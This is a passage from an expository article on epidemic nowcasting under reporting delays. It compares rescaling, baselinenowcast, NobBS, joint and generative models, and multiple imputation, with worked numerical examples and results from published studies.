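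Insurers have the same problem when they estimate how much they still have to pay for a year's accidents. Van Oirbeek and Verdonck (2026), in *Conditional Prediction for Macro-Level Claims Reserving*, worked out the size of the gap for a model in which the share paid so far varies around its average π. A number c, the concentration, describes how regular the share is, with higher values meaning less variation. The expected outstanding amount exceeds the chain ladder's estimate by the factor

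cπ / (cπ − 1)

In the example, the chain ladder expects 126 more cases for week 7. If c = 100, the share typically varies from 0.4 by about 0.05, and the expected number of missing cases rises to 129, for a total of 213. If c = 20, the share varies by about 0.11, and the expected total is 228. At a dengue-like share of 0.05, even c = 100 raises the expected number of missing cases by a quarter. With c = 20, the formula divides by zero, because the share can come so close to zero that the possible final counts have no finite average, though their median still exists.

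The median is much less affected. With c = 20 and a share of 0.4, it is about 212, almost the same as the rescaled count. Plain division therefore gives a reasonable middle value but omits the long upper tail. This omission matters little if a forecaster is judged on the median, but a hospital preparing for a bad week needs to know about the tail.

The result assumes that the forecaster knows nothing else about the size of the total. It also requires a value for c, which is hard to estimate from a short history. In simulations, Van Oirbeek and Verdonck's estimate of c was on average 31% too high with ten years of claims and 89% too high with seven. Overestimating c makes the share look steadier than it is. With ten years of claims, using the estimate instead of the true value lowered the coverage of their intervals by 6.4 percentage points.

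Error in the estimated share biases rescaled counts in the opposite direction, upward. For dengue, a four-week window could easily produce reporting factors of 15 and 29. These average 22, not 20, so the rescaled counts would on average be about 10% too high. A longer history shrinks this error, but it can't remove the real variation in the share from week to week.

### Models that predict each week from the last

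Many forecasting models predict each week's cases from the week before. Slater and Bebeziqi (2025), in *Modelling Under-Reported Data*, examined what incomplete counts do to the simplest of these, the Poisson autoregression. The number of cases in week t follows a Poisson distribution with mean

λ_t = ν + φ X_{t−1}

where X_{t−1} is last week's count, φ is the number of new cases that each of those cases causes, and ν is the number that come from elsewhere. If each infection passes on after exactly one week, φ is the reproduction number.

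Slater and Bebeziqi then assumed that each case is recorded with probability π. A model fitted to the recorded cases underestimates φ, because randomly losing cases weakens the link between one week's count and the next. For φ = 0.8, ν = 5 and π = 0.4, their formulas imply an estimated φ of about 0.52.

Dividing every count by the true reporting probability, π, does not recover φ or ν. In a simulated series of 200 points with π = 0.4, the estimate of φ stayed at 0.52, because multiplying a whole series by 2.5 does not change the correlation between neighbouring weeks. The estimate of ν became 12 instead of 5, so the model attributed too many cases to outside sources and too few to local spread. The corrected counts also varied more than a Poisson model allows. Slater and Bebeziqi note that a published study of rotavirus in Germany used a similar correction.

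They also fitted the model to rotavirus cases in Saarland, a small German state. When the model allowed for missing cases, it estimated that 27% of cases were reported. Without that allowance, its estimate of local spread was much lower and its estimate of cases from outside was higher.

These results concern a series in which every week is permanently incomplete. Late reporting affects only the last few weeks, so a forecaster with years of final counts will estimate φ almost correctly even if the last six weeks are rescaled. The error is then mostly in the starting point of the forecast. With φ = 0.8, an error of 30 cases in the newest week becomes an error of 24 cases in next week's forecast. A new outbreak, where the history is short and most of it is still incomplete, is much closer to the case Slater and Bebeziqi studied.

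### Measuring the error from past nowcasts

baselinenowcast keeps the division but adds a measure of how wrong it tends to be. It works in four steps.

1. It estimates the reported shares with the chain ladder and calculates a point nowcast, a single estimate for each incomplete week. For week 7 of the example, it expects about 127 more cases.
2. It removes the newest diagonal of the reporting triangle, which recreates the data as they stood a week earlier. It estimates the shares again from this older triangle and makes the nowcast that a forecaster would have made then. It repeats this for many past weeks.
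3. It compares the number of late reports that each past nowcast predicted with the number that arrived. It then fits a negative binomial distribution to the differences, with a separate κ for each lag. As before, a smaller κ means more variation.
4. It draws many values from that distribution for the reports still missing and adds each one to the count already published.

Some of the past weeks are still incomplete, so step 3 compares only the reports that were due by now. For example, at the end of week 5 the method would have predicted 91 more reports for that week over the following two weeks, and 90 arrived. This partial comparison is valid because randomly removing part of a negative binomial count leaves κ unchanged.

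The example data are so regular that the errors are close to zero, but real errors are larger. If κ were 20, the 127 missing cases would have a standard deviation of about 30, and the 95% interval for week 7 would run from about 158 to 277. A Poisson distribution, which allows no extra variation, would give an interval of about 189 to 233.

The past errors include the noise in small first counts, mistakes in the estimated shares and any drift in reporting speed, so the method doesn't need to model each one separately. Sandra Flores Alvarado, another reviewer, objected that the final nowcast still rests on a single fixed estimate of the delays and may miss the variability of a live outbreak. The method partly addresses this by re-estimating the delays for every past nowcast. But if reporting becomes more erratic than it was during the weeks used in step 2, the intervals will be too narrow.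 They also never extend below the published count, so they are unsuitable for an agency that often revises its counts downwards.

The method's performance depends on how it estimates the spread. It began as a benchmark in the German COVID-19 Nowcast Hub, which compared nowcasts of hospital admissions. Johnson and colleagues found a bug in how the original code estimated the spread. Their corrected version had a weighted interval score 12% lower (better) than the original at national level and 9% lower across age groups.

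On the German data, the 50% intervals contained 55% of outcomes and the 95% intervals contained 96%, so the method's stated uncertainty was about right and slightly cautious. About half of its total score came from the width of the intervals, and most of the rest from estimates that were too low. This test was somewhat easier than live use because Johnson and colleagues worked from a cleaned final version of the data and estimated seven-day totals, which smooth out daily noise. They used the final version because nobody had systematically archived the daily ones. On norovirus cases in England, the 90% intervals contained 90% of outcomes.

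The table gives the weighted interval score, relative to the default settings, for each change tested on the German data. Values below 1 are improvements.

| Change to the default | All age groups | Children under five |
|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates for each weekday | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| Twice as much training data | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Completed rows only | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Half as much training data | 1.08 | 1.16 |
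| Delays and errors borrowed from national data | 1.14 | 2.28 |

The score is measured in cases, so the overall figures mostly reflect older patients. The default method scored about 46 for people aged 60 to 79 but only 4 for children under five. Separate weekday estimates helped most for people over 80 and for the newest seven days, where the correction is largest. They made the nowcasts worse for young children, who have few admissions on any given weekday.

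Borrowing the national delays improved the score by only 1% even in the age group where it worked best. Johnson and colleagues still expect it to help when a group has very few cases or its delays are changing fast. In early February 2022, a few weeks after delays had changed sharply among children aged 5 to 14, borrowing did slightly better than the default.

The package produces a set of possible final counts for each recent week. Passing only the median to a forecasting model amounts to plain rescaling and gives the same narrow intervals. Johnson and colleagues also acknowledge a limitation that better intervals can't fix. Their method estimates the delays separately from the course of the epidemic, so an error in the delays carries over into the case estimates, and the trend in earlier weeks can't correct it.

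## How does a joint model estimate cases and delays together?

Instead of rescaling recent counts, a forecaster can keep them as reported and use a model that allows for their being too low. In the simplest version, the forecaster still estimates beforehand what share of cases has been reported. A full joint model estimates these shares and the course of the epidemic together from the same reporting triangle, so the trend in earlier weeks can make its estimates less sensitive to a noisy first report.

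### The mean offset

Many forecasting models are regressions that describe the logarithm of the expected count as a sum of terms, such as a level, a trend and a seasonal effect. Beesley and colleagues convert such a model from final counts to reported counts by adding one known term:

log E[N_t(d)] = log E[N_t(∞)] + log π(d)

The added term is the mean offset. In week 7 of the example, π(0) is 0.4 and its logarithm is −0.92, so an expected final count of 210 cases gives an expected first report of 84. The forecaster includes the offset when fitting the model and drops it when forecasting, so the forecasts are of final counts.

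A Poisson regression with constant weekly percentage growth, fitted to the seven published counts, estimates growth of 0.4% a week and forecasts about 131 cases for week 8. With the offsets, the same regression estimates growth of 13.5% a week and forecasts about 257 cases. That is probably too high, because the example's final counts rise by a roughly steady number of cases rather than a steady percentage, but the offsets move the forecast in the right direction.

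The offset also preserves the amount of information in each count. In a Poisson model, a count of n has a relative error of about 1/√n, so the 84 cases first reported for week 7 have an error of 11%. Rescaling turns them into 210, for which the same model assumes an error of only 7%. The difference is much larger for dengue in Puerto Rico, where a first report of two cases has an error of 71%, but after rescaling the model would treat it as 40 cases with an error of 16%.

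Zeros also distort a joint model's estimates less. If the model predicts 48 final dengue cases and 5% of cases are expected to appear in the first report, the expected first count is 2.4, and a Poisson count with that mean is zero 9% of the time. A zero therefore lowers the estimate only moderately, whereas rescaling gives an estimate of zero.

The method needs a log link, meaning a model for the logarithm of the expected count, because multiplying by the reported share π(d) then becomes adding a known term, which standard regression software accepts. Compartmental models lack that form, but the obstacle is largely practical. Custom fitting code can multiply an epidemic model's output by the reported share, and some joint models do this.

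Forecasters usually model the new reports at each lag with the offset log(π(d) − π(d − 1)), where π(d) is the share of the final count reported by lag d. That logarithm exists only if the share rises at every lag. If counts are typically revised down from 50 to 40, the share falls from 1.25 to 1, and the difference of −0.25 has no logarithm. Beesley and colleagues model running totals instead, which requires only that π(d) is positive. The offset for the first report is then log 1.25, or 0.22, so the model predicts that first reports will exceed final counts by a quarter.

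They also estimate π(d) beforehand and treat it as exact so that forecasters can use existing software. The fit therefore ignores uncertainty about reporting, which is a large part of the error for dengue because a short history leaves the reporting factor very uncertain.

### Treating the delays as unknown

A full joint model estimates the shares as well. NobBS, short for Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing, is an R package by McGough and colleagues with a fairly simple model of this kind:

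n_t(d) ~ Poisson(λ_t β_d)

log λ_t ~ Normal(log λ_{t−1}, σ²)

(β_0, …, β_τ) ~ Dirichlet(θ_0, …, θ_τ)

The symbol ~ means "has the distribution". As before, n_t(d) is the number of new reports for week t at lag d. The expected final count is λ_t, and β_d is the fraction of cases reported at exactly lag d, so the reported share π(d) is the sum of β_0 through β_d.

The Poisson line alone is the regression that reproduces the chain ladder. The normal distribution beneath it links neighbouring weeks, which the chain ladder does not do. The logarithm of the expected weekly count follows a random walk, in which each week's value is the previous week's plus a random step of typical size σ. The model estimates σ from the data.

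The Dirichlet distribution describes sets of fractions that add up to 1. Here it is a prior, which represents what the forecaster thinks about the delays before seeing the data, and its parameters act like imaginary past cases. In an example from McGough and colleagues, a forecaster who knows that dengue reports are slow sets the parameters to 3, 30, 50, 10, 4 and 3. This has the same effect as adding 100 earlier cases, three of which were reported in the first week. In their tests they used only ten imaginary cases, so the real data soon outweighed the prior. Using a prior that treated all delays as equally likely made no material difference.

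To fit the model, the software draws thousands of sets of values for the λs and βs that are plausible given the priors and the reporting triangle. For each set, it simulates the reports still missing and adds them to those already received. This gives thousands of possible final counts for each recent week. Their spread reflects uncertainty about the delays and the trend, as well as chance variation in the reports.

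A simplified version with normal distributions shows how the trend and the reports combine. Suppose the final count for week 6 of the example is 200 and the number of cases typically changes by about 10% a week. Before any reports for week 7 arrive, the random walk implies about 200 cases with a standard deviation of 20. The 84 first reports, after rescaling, imply 210 with a standard deviation of 17.7. The best combination weights each estimate by one over its squared standard deviation, so the weight on the trend is

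(1/20²) / (1/20² + 1/17.7²) = 0.44

The combined estimate is 0.44 × 200 + 0.56 × 210, or about 206. Its standard deviation is about 13, smaller than that of either source. If agencies had initially received only 5% of cases, the rescaled figure would have a standard deviation of about 63, and the trend would get 91% of the weight. The nowcast would then be about 201 and would mostly repeat the week 6 figure.

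### Why turning points show up late

Suppose the epidemic turned and week 7 really had 120 cases, down from 200. If 5% of cases are reported by now, six would have arrived. Dividing six by 5% gives 120, with a standard deviation of about 48, and combining this with the trend gives an estimate of 188. The model would show a fall of 12 cases when the real fall was 80. If 40% were reported by now, the estimate would be 145, and a week later, with 70% reported, it would be about 129.

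The delay in detecting the change therefore depends on how quickly reports arrive and how much the model lets cases vary from week to week. A forecaster can adjust this variation through the prior on σ. For a smoother curve, McGough and colleagues suggest a prior that implies weekly changes of around 10%. This prior removes more noise from first reports but makes sudden real changes harder to see.

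A joint model can also overestimate cases when early reports jump. McGough and colleagues found that NobBS greatly overestimated the final dengue count in two weeks, one in August 1998 and one in August 2010, though its estimates were corrected the week after. The number of cases reported in the first week had jumped by 16 and 17, after ten weeks in which it had typically changed by two or three. If only 4% of cases are reported in the first week, 16 extra reports imply about 400 extra cases. A jump this large is almost impossible under a fixed delay pattern unless cases have risen, so the model estimated a large rise in cases. Some clinics had probably reported faster than usual.

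### How NobBS performed

McGough and colleagues made a nowcast for each of 989 weeks of dengue in Puerto Rico and 170 weeks of flu-like illness in the United States. They refitted the model each week to a moving window of 104 weeks for dengue and 27 for flu-like illness. For comparison, they used Höhle and an der Heiden's software, set to assume constant delays and treat each week separately.

In dengue weeks with at least one first report, the typical error relative to the true count was 0.46 for NobBS and 1.24 for the comparison model, which could not produce a nowcast in the other 45% of weeks. Over the full series, the NobBS error was 0.60. Its 95% intervals contained 87% of the final counts, so they were somewhat too narrow. The link between weeks also made the nowcasts less erratic. The average error in the estimated week-to-week change was 23 cases with NobBS and 50 without the link.

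For flu-like illness, where most cases are reported immediately, the link mattered much less. The relative error was 7.4% for NobBS and 6.2% for the comparison model. Both models had poor intervals, with those of NobBS so wide that they contained every outcome and those of the comparison model containing none. For this disease, McGough and colleagues used a negative binomial distribution with a prior that centres κ on 3, which lets the reports at each lag vary by more than half their mean. That probably explains much of the excess width.

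A further test used simulated flu-like illness data with erratic reporting. The share of cases reported immediately varied at random between 20% and 90% in busy weeks and between 0% and 65% in quiet weeks. The relative error of NobBS rose to 0.30, about four times its error on the real data, but the comparison model's error was twice as large. Although NobBS assumes a single delay pattern throughout its window, it did better because it used the previous weeks' cases, which limited how far an unusual first report could move the estimate.

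The length of the window affects the estimates of the delays and the random walk differently. A five-week window often followed changes in dengue reporting better than a 104-week window, but its estimates of σ were very unstable and its relative error was 7.4, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for windows of 12, 27 and 104 weeks. The window must therefore be long enough to show how much the epidemic normally varies, even if reporting has changed during that time.

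The yearly results are less reassuring for use in outbreaks. In 2006, with 734 dengue cases, NobBS gave an average probability of 0.77 to the range of 25 cases that contained the final count. In 2010, with 6,820 cases, the average was 0.055. It is easy to score well in quiet years because the final count nearly always falls in the lowest range.

### A known change in reporting speed

In the German *E. coli* outbreak, reporting sped up after the request to health offices on 23 May 2011. Höhle and an der Heiden built this date into a joint model. They describe the delay through its hazard, h(d), which is the probability that a report arrives at lag d if it has not arrived earlier. In the example disease, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of reports arrive at lags 0 to 3, so the hazards are 0.4, 0.5, 0.67 and 1. Their model for the hazard is

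logit h_t(d) = γ_d + η W_t(d)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. The γ_d terms set the usual delay pattern, and W is 1 for reports due on or after 23 May and 0 for earlier ones. A single number, η, speeds up or slows down reporting at every lag. If a change doubled the odds in the example, the reported shares would become 0.57, 0.86, 0.97 and 1, and the estimate from the 84 first reports for week 7 would fall from 210 cases to 147. Because W depends on the date of the report, the change also applies to patients who entered hospital before 23 May but had not yet been reported.

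They modelled the epidemic itself with a smooth curve that can bend at several points, instead of a random walk. They allowed no bends near the end of the series, where few reports have arrived and the curve could veer away from the true trend.

Höhle and an der Heiden tested their joint model on daily hospital admissions for a severe kidney complication of the infection. On each day from 2 June to 4 July, they estimated admissions for the days between 3 and 12 days earlier, making 330 nowcasts in all. They skipped the most recent days because chance dominated those estimates. They used the ranked probability score, which is closely related to the weighted interval score and is also better when lower. The joint model scored 1.39, compared with 1.77 for a model with constant delays and no link between days. The simple division they adapted from Lawless scored 15.23, partly because it estimates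 zero admissions with complete certainty whenever no reports have arrived. The joint model's 95% intervals missed 9% of outcomes, so they were a little too narrow.

A version that ignored right-truncation did surprisingly well, with an overall score of 1.79. For the most recent days it beat the constant-delay model that corrected for truncation. Ignoring truncation makes delays look too short, and the real delays had just become shorter, so the errors partly cancelled.

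Early in the outbreak, the joint model was no better than the others, although it was the only one that allowed for the change in reporting. Höhle and an der Heiden found that combining a flexible delay model with a flexible epidemic curve led to too much extrapolation when few data were available. This is a serious weakness because decisions are hardest at that stage. The model also requires knowing when reporting changed. McGough and colleagues point out that forecasters rarely know this at the time, and dengue reporting varied irregularly, with no single change date to include.

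### Pooling regions

A small region may have too few cases to estimate its own reporting delays. In *A modelling approach for correcting reporting delays in disease surveillance data*, Bastos, Economou and colleagues (2018) share information between regions while allowing them to differ. Their model has random walks over weeks and lags, so it assumes that similar fractions of reports arrive at neighbouring lags, and it adds effects for each region. It uses a negative binomial distribution for the counts, and they fitted it with a fast approximation instead of random sampling. The approximation slightly underestimated the upper end of the range of possible counts, but it made the model practical for routine use. A Brazilian warning system runs the model for dengue in 790 municipalities.

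Eight versions of the model were compared for severe respiratory illness across 22 health regions in the state of Paraná. The best one gave each region its own delay pattern but had the epidemic follow the same course over time in all of them. The regions apparently differed more in how quickly they reported cases than in when the disease rose and fell.

In the Paraná data, the model also warned of an epidemic two weeks before the official counts did. At the end of week 14 of 2017, the database held 59 cases for week 13 and 29 for week 14. Both were below the epidemic threshold of 64.6, and the counts seemed to be falling, but the model estimated that activity had already passed the threshold. The final count for week 13 was 71, but the official count for that week did not pass the threshold until the end of week 16. This is one episode, and Bastos and colleagues do not report how often the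 model would have raised a false alarm.

### Modelling the total directly

NobBS and the model by Bastos and colleagues treat the reports at each lag as independent once the expected counts are fixed, and add them up to get the final count. This ignores the fact that faster reporting leaves fewer cases to report later. Suppose a model predicts that 80 of week 7's cases will be reported at lag 0 and 120 later, but 100 are reported at lag 0. If the offices were simply quick that week, fewer than 120 cases remain to be reported. A model with independent lags will still predict at least 120 more, because it can explain the high first report only by chance or a higher number of cases.

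Stoner and Economou (2019), in *Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data*, model the final count directly, with a negative binomial distribution around a smooth trend, and then divide it among the lags. The number arriving at lag 0 is a random share of the total, the number at lag 1 is a random share of what remains, and so on. As in the model by Höhle and an der Heiden, the expected share at each lag is the hazard, but here the actual share varies around it from week to week, by an amount the model estimates. The counts across lags then follow a generalized Dirichlet-multinomial distribution.

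Stoner and Economou fitted the model to dengue cases in Rio de Janeiro and calculated 95% intervals for the fraction of cases reported in each of the first weeks. The intervals contained slightly more than 95% of the observed fractions. When they removed the extra variation, so that each case independently had the same chance of arriving, the intervals contained less than two-thirds. A model without the extra variation will overestimate cases in many weeks when reporting is unusually quick. In nowcasts and forecasts from a single date, the full model's central estimates were almost identical to those of a model with independent lags, but its intervals were narrower.

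A larger test used COVID-19 deaths in English hospitals. Stoner, Economou and Halliday (2020), in *A Powerful Modelling Framework for Nowcasting and Forecasting COVID-19 and Other Diseases*, refitted five models every day from 15 April to 4 May 2020 and estimated that day's deaths in each of seven regions. The table gives the overall results, in deaths per region per day. Bias is the average amount by which the central estimate was too high.

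| Model | Typical error | Bias | Width of 95% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stoner and colleagues, total modelled directly | 13 | 2 | 48 | 96% |
| Same trends and delays, independent lags | 12 | 3 | 58 | 99% |
| Based on Bastos and colleagues | 17 | 10 | 79 | 99% |
| NobBS, all past data | 19 | 13 | 83 | 98% |
| NobBS, 14-day window | 18 | 10 | 70 | 97% |

Deaths were falling throughout the test. A random walk predicts no change from the day before, so the models that use one kept overestimating deaths. Stoner and colleagues attribute most of the difference in bias to their use of smooth curves, which can continue a decline. They also included a weekly reporting cycle, which NobBS lacks, and allowed the delays to change over time. In several regions, the share of deaths reported within two days rose from around 50% to around 70% in two weeks, too quickly for even a 14-day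 window to follow well.

The model in the second row of the table had the same trends and delay patterns but independent lags. Its central estimates were equally good, so modelling the total directly mainly made the intervals narrower. The test was also limited to twenty days from a single declining phase, and Stoner and colleagues designed the model that performed best.

### One step or several

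Many health agencies want to know the reproduction number, R, as well as case counts. They usually work stepwise, estimating the final counts and then entering them into a separate method for estimating R. A joint model can estimate both at once if it replaces the random walk with an equation for how infections spread. Lison, Abbott and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number*. They call the joint version generative because it describes the whole process that produces the data, from infection to report.

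The generative model uses the renewal equation, in which today's infections arise from earlier ones:

E[I_t] = R_t Σ ψ_s I_{t−s}

I_t is the number of infections on day t, and ψ_s is the probability that one person infects another s days after becoming infected. The model then spreads the infections over the incubation period to get the expected number of people who fall ill each day, and multiplies that number by the probability of each reporting delay, as in the other joint models. R follows a random walk, so the model projects that the current rate of spread will continue. The stepwise version places the random walk on the number of cases, so it projects that case numbers will stay level.

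Lison and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics in which R started at 2 and later fell to 0.8. They set reporting delays to match Swiss hospital data, with about half of cases reported within a week of the first symptoms. The table gives the weighted interval score (lower is better) for estimates made at the end of the same week.

| Phase | Cases, stepwise | Cases, generative | R, stepwise | R, generative |
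|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth before the peak | 22.7 | 11.2 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Peak | 19.3 | 28.1 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Decline after the peak | 12.1 | 10.3 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Later suppression | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the growth phase, the stepwise approach estimated too few cases and pulled R towards 1, the value at which an epidemic neither grows nor shrinks. This bias came from the random walk in the first step, which flattened the recent case estimates before the second step began. Using a smoothing method that can continue a trend removed most of the bias, but not all of it.

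At the peak, the generative model did worse than the random walk because it continued the growth that had just ended. In the example disease, cases grew by 11% from week 5 to 200 in week 6, so a model that continues this rate expects 222 in week 7. If the true count is 120 and only 5% of cases have been reported, combining the expected 222 with the reports gives about 207, which is still higher than in week 6. The random walk would give 188, a fall. Both approaches took more than a week to detect a change in R, and their case estimates were about equally good by two weeks after the change.

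Lison and colleagues prefer the generative default because a method that drifts towards R = 1 predicts a change in the epidemic without evidence for one. The results support this preference for most purposes, since growth and decline usually last for weeks and the peak is brief. But an agency deciding whether a new restriction has worked needs to detect a turning point, and there the estimate for the current week mainly reflects the model's assumption.

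When a joint model lets both the delays and the epidemic change, it can explain a low first report in two ways. If 48 cases arrive for week 7 and the model predicts a total of 222, cases may have fallen to 120, or reporting may have slowed so that only 22% of cases have arrived instead of 40%. The model divides the shortfall between these explanations according to its assumptions. A wrong assumption about the epidemic can therefore distort the estimated delays, which then affect the estimates for other weeks. Estimating delays from past reports alone, as the chain ladder does, avoids this problem.

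To test the effect of a wrong assumption, Lison and colleagues gave the models an incubation period that was 50% too short or 50% too long. The generative model's case estimates barely changed, but estimates of R became worse for every approach. This is good evidence that the model tolerates a wrong input, but weaker evidence about a wrong structure, because the team simulated the epidemics with the same renewal equation that the model uses. The equation would be wrong for the *E. coli* outbreak in Germany, which came from contaminated sprouts and spread little from person to person, so past infections were of little use for predicting future ones.

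Lison and colleagues also tested the models on real data, a line list of 25,831 people admitted to hospital with COVID-19 in Switzerland from January 2020 to March 2021. The results matched the simulations. For the current week, the generative model's score was 37–67% lower than the stepwise one's in every phase except the peak of the second wave, where the stepwise score was 65% lower. The true counts were unknown because 33% of the patients had no recorded date of first symptoms, so the team used late estimates averaged over the models as the truth. At the start of the epidemic, both approaches estimated too few cases, probably because they underestimated the delays from only a handful of admissions.

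Missing dates are another reason to use a single model. The stepwise approach first fills them in with random draws. Repeating the whole analysis for many sets of draws takes too much computing, so Lison and colleagues used one set, which made the stepwise intervals too narrow. The generative model estimates the probability that a date is missing and allows for every possible date at once. In simulations with 20–60% of dates missing, this lowered the score (lower is better) for case estimates made two weeks later by 26–78%. It made no clear difference to estimates of R, where uncertainty about delays and the spread of infection was much larger.

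Lison and colleagues added the renewal equation and the treatment of missing dates to epinowcast, an open-source R package for joint models. Forecasters can combine these with delays that change over time and with weekday effects. The package suits those who are willing to forecast with its epidemic model. Those who already have a different forecasting model can still correct recent counts with a joint model, as McGough and colleagues suggest for teams that forecast influenza, and use its estimates as input to their own model.

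## How does backcast imputation carry uncertainty into the forecast?

Backcast imputation runs the forecasting model on many versions of the recent counts, whereas rescaling uses only one. The forecaster draws a plausible final count for each incomplete week, runs the model on the completed series, and repeats this with new draws. The pooled forecasts therefore reflect uncertainty about the recent counts as well as the future.

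Suppose three draws for weeks 5, 6 and 7 of the example disease are (176, 209, 231), (184, 195, 188) and (181, 203, 214). A forecaster who expects last week's growth rate to continue gets 255, 181 and 226 cases for week 8. The rescaled series gives only one forecast, about 220.

Statisticians developed this method, called multiple imputation, for surveys with unanswered questions. In disease data, the missing value is the final count, and the published count is strong but imperfect evidence of it. The method works well only if the draws vary by the right amount and if errors in neighbouring weeks are correlated as they are in real reporting.

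### The spread of a single draw

Let n be the count published by lag d and N the unknown final count. Suppose each case has the same chance π of reaching the agency by lag d, independently of the others. The probability of seeing n reports is then

P(n | N) = C(N, n) πⁿ (1 − π)^(N − n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n cases out of N. To turn this into a distribution for N, the forecaster needs a prior, a statement of how plausible each final count was before any reports came in. A convenient choice gives each N a weight proportional to 1/N, so that a total between 10 and 20 is as plausible as one between 100 and 200. Multiplying the two gives

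P(N | n) = C(N − 1, n − 1) πⁿ (1 − π)^(N − n)

This is a negative binomial distribution, the same one that describes how many times a person must toss a coin to get n heads when each toss has a chance π of landing heads. Each head takes 1/π tosses on average, with a variance of (1 − π)/π², and the n waiting times add up. The final count therefore has

mean n/π and variance n(1 − π)/π²

The mean is the rescaled count. In the example, week 5 has 162 cases and a share of 0.9, which gives a standard deviation of 4.5. The standard deviation rises to 9.3 for week 6 and 17.7 for week 7. A 95% interval for week 7 runs from about 177 to 247, so the data are consistent with either a fall since week 6 or a rise of more than 20%.

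The choice of prior has little effect on the week 7 estimate because 84 cases have already been reported. A flat prior, which gives equal weight to every N, produces slightly higher estimates than the 1/N prior, and baselinenowcast uses these. Höhle and an der Heiden use a prior whose mean and spread the forecaster chooses, and it approaches the 1/N prior as it becomes vaguer. If the forecaster expects about 200 cases, give or take 47, their formula gives 209 for week 7, with a standard deviation of 16.6. With only two reports, the same prior would largely determine the estimate.

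### The truncated normal

Beesley and colleagues draw final counts from a normal distribution with the same mean and nearly the same variance, cut off at the published count:

N_t(∞) ~ TruncNormal( N_t(d)/π, |1 − π| · N_t(d)/π² )

The draw must be larger than the published count if π is below 1 and smaller if π is above 1. The absolute value keeps the variance positive for systems that usually revise their counts down, where the coin-tossing argument no longer applies because the probability of reporting a case cannot exceed 1. For example, a first count of 50 with π = 1.25 gives draws around 40 with a standard deviation of 2.8.

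The cut-off lies √(n(1 − π)) standard deviations from the centre. For week 7 this distance is seven standard deviations, so the cut-off has no practical effect. With two dengue reports and a share of 0.05, the distance is only 1.4 standard deviations, so the cut-off removes part of the lower tail and raises the average draw from 40 to about 45. The upper tail is still too short, because the 95% interval ends near 95, compared with about 110 under the negative binomial distribution.

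When no reports have arrived, both the mean and the variance in the formula are zero, so every draw is zero, which hides the uncertainty in the estimate. A flat prior would give an average of 19 missing dengue cases and a standard deviation just as large. Höhle and an der Heiden found a similar problem with Lawless's method, which also uses a normal approximation. In their test on the German *E. coli* outbreak, 16% of final counts fell outside its 95% intervals, compared with 5% for their own method with constant delays. They concluded that the normal approximation is unwarranted for such small counts.

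The formula also fails when the average revision is zero but individual revisions are not. If an agency raises half of its first counts by 10% and lowers the other half by 10%, the share is close to 1, the variance is close to zero, and the draws barely differ from the published count. In this case, a forecaster needs to estimate the spread from past revisions instead of from the share.

### Doubt about the share itself

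So far the share π has been a known number. In practice the forecaster estimates it, and it also varies from week to week. An error of size s in the share changes the rescaled count by about

n · s / π²

For week 7, a standard error of 0.05 on the share of 0.4 adds a standard deviation of 84 × 0.05/0.16, or about 26 cases. That is more than the 17.7 from random variation in when reports arrive. Together they give a standard deviation of about 32.

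As an epidemic grows, the percentage error from chance shrinks, but the error from the share does not. If the first report for week 7 were 8,400 cases instead of 84, the error from chance would fall from 8.5% to 0.8%, while the error from the share would stay at 12.5%. Leaving out the error from the share therefore does the most harm when counts are large. Suppose a flu surveillance system receives 20,000 visits in a first report, with an expected share of 0.8 that typically moves by 0.02 from week to week. The formula with a fixed share gives a standard deviation of 0.3%, while the real error is about 2.5%.

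For dengue, by contrast, chance contributes more error than uncertainty in the share. With two reports and a share of 0.05, chance alone gives an error of 69%. Four weeks of history might leave a standard error of 0.016 on the share, and including it raises the total error only to 76%.

Beesley and colleagues held π fixed in all their analyses. They argue that drawing the final counts substantially reduces the harm from relying on a single estimate of the share. That is reasonable for sparse data like their dengue series, but much less so for the flu example above, because draws centred on the wrong value do not help much. If the true share for week 7 were 0.5, the final count would be 168, more than two standard deviations below the average draw of 210.

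As a remedy, they suggest drawing a new value of π for each imputation from a normal distribution around the estimate, but they did not test this. They expect it to help where past reporting varied a lot for no known reason. When π is small, a normal distribution can produce extreme or negative reporting factors. For example, with an estimate of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.016, about one draw in 160 falls below 0.01, which makes the factor either negative or greater than 100. Drawing the logarithm of π instead avoids negative values and makes extreme factors rarer.

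Höhle and an der Heiden's method for constant delays accounts for uncertainty in the estimated share of cases reported so far. It uses the same fractions as the earlier calculation, which works backwards from the longest delay. Because each fraction is estimated from a limited number of cases, the method draws a plausible value for each one. It multiplies the remainders (one minus each fraction) to get the reported shares, then calculates the probability of every possible final count for each recent day. It repeats this with new draws and averages the probabilities. It needs only 100 to 1,000 repetitions because it averages whole distributions rather than single random counts.

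Applied to the example disease, the calculation gives roughly these standard deviations, in cases:

| Week | Estimate | Chance in reports | Estimated share | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 180 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 200 | 9.3 | 5.2 | 10.6 |
| 7 | 210 | 17.7 | 9.1 | 19.9 |

The share adds little uncertainty because the invented reports are so regular. A standard error of 0.05 would mean much less regular reporting. The calculation also covers only the error from estimating the share from few cases. It assumes that the true share never changes, so for a large, irregular system its draws would still be too close together.

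### Combining the forecasts

Once the forecaster has M completed series and a forecast from each, the forecasts have to become one. Beesley and colleagues use a set of formulas known as Rubin's rules, after the statistician Donald Rubin. The combined forecast is the average of the M forecasts. Its variance is

T = W + (1 + 1/M) · B

W, the average of the forecasting model's variances, measures how uncertain the future would be if the recent past were known. B, the variance between the M central forecasts, measures how much the forecast depends on which version of the recent past is true. The extra B/M accounts for the randomness that remains when averaging only a few random draws.

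Take a simple model that expects next week's count to equal this week's, with a typical change of 20 cases. Then W is 20², or 400. The central forecast is whatever the forecaster drew for week 7, so B is the variance of those draws, 315. With ten draws,

T = 400 + 1.1 × 315 = 746.5

The standard deviation is about 27. A forecaster who used only the rescaled count would report 20, making the intervals about a quarter too narrow. If the share also has a standard error of 0.05, B rises to about 1,004 and the standard deviation to about 39.

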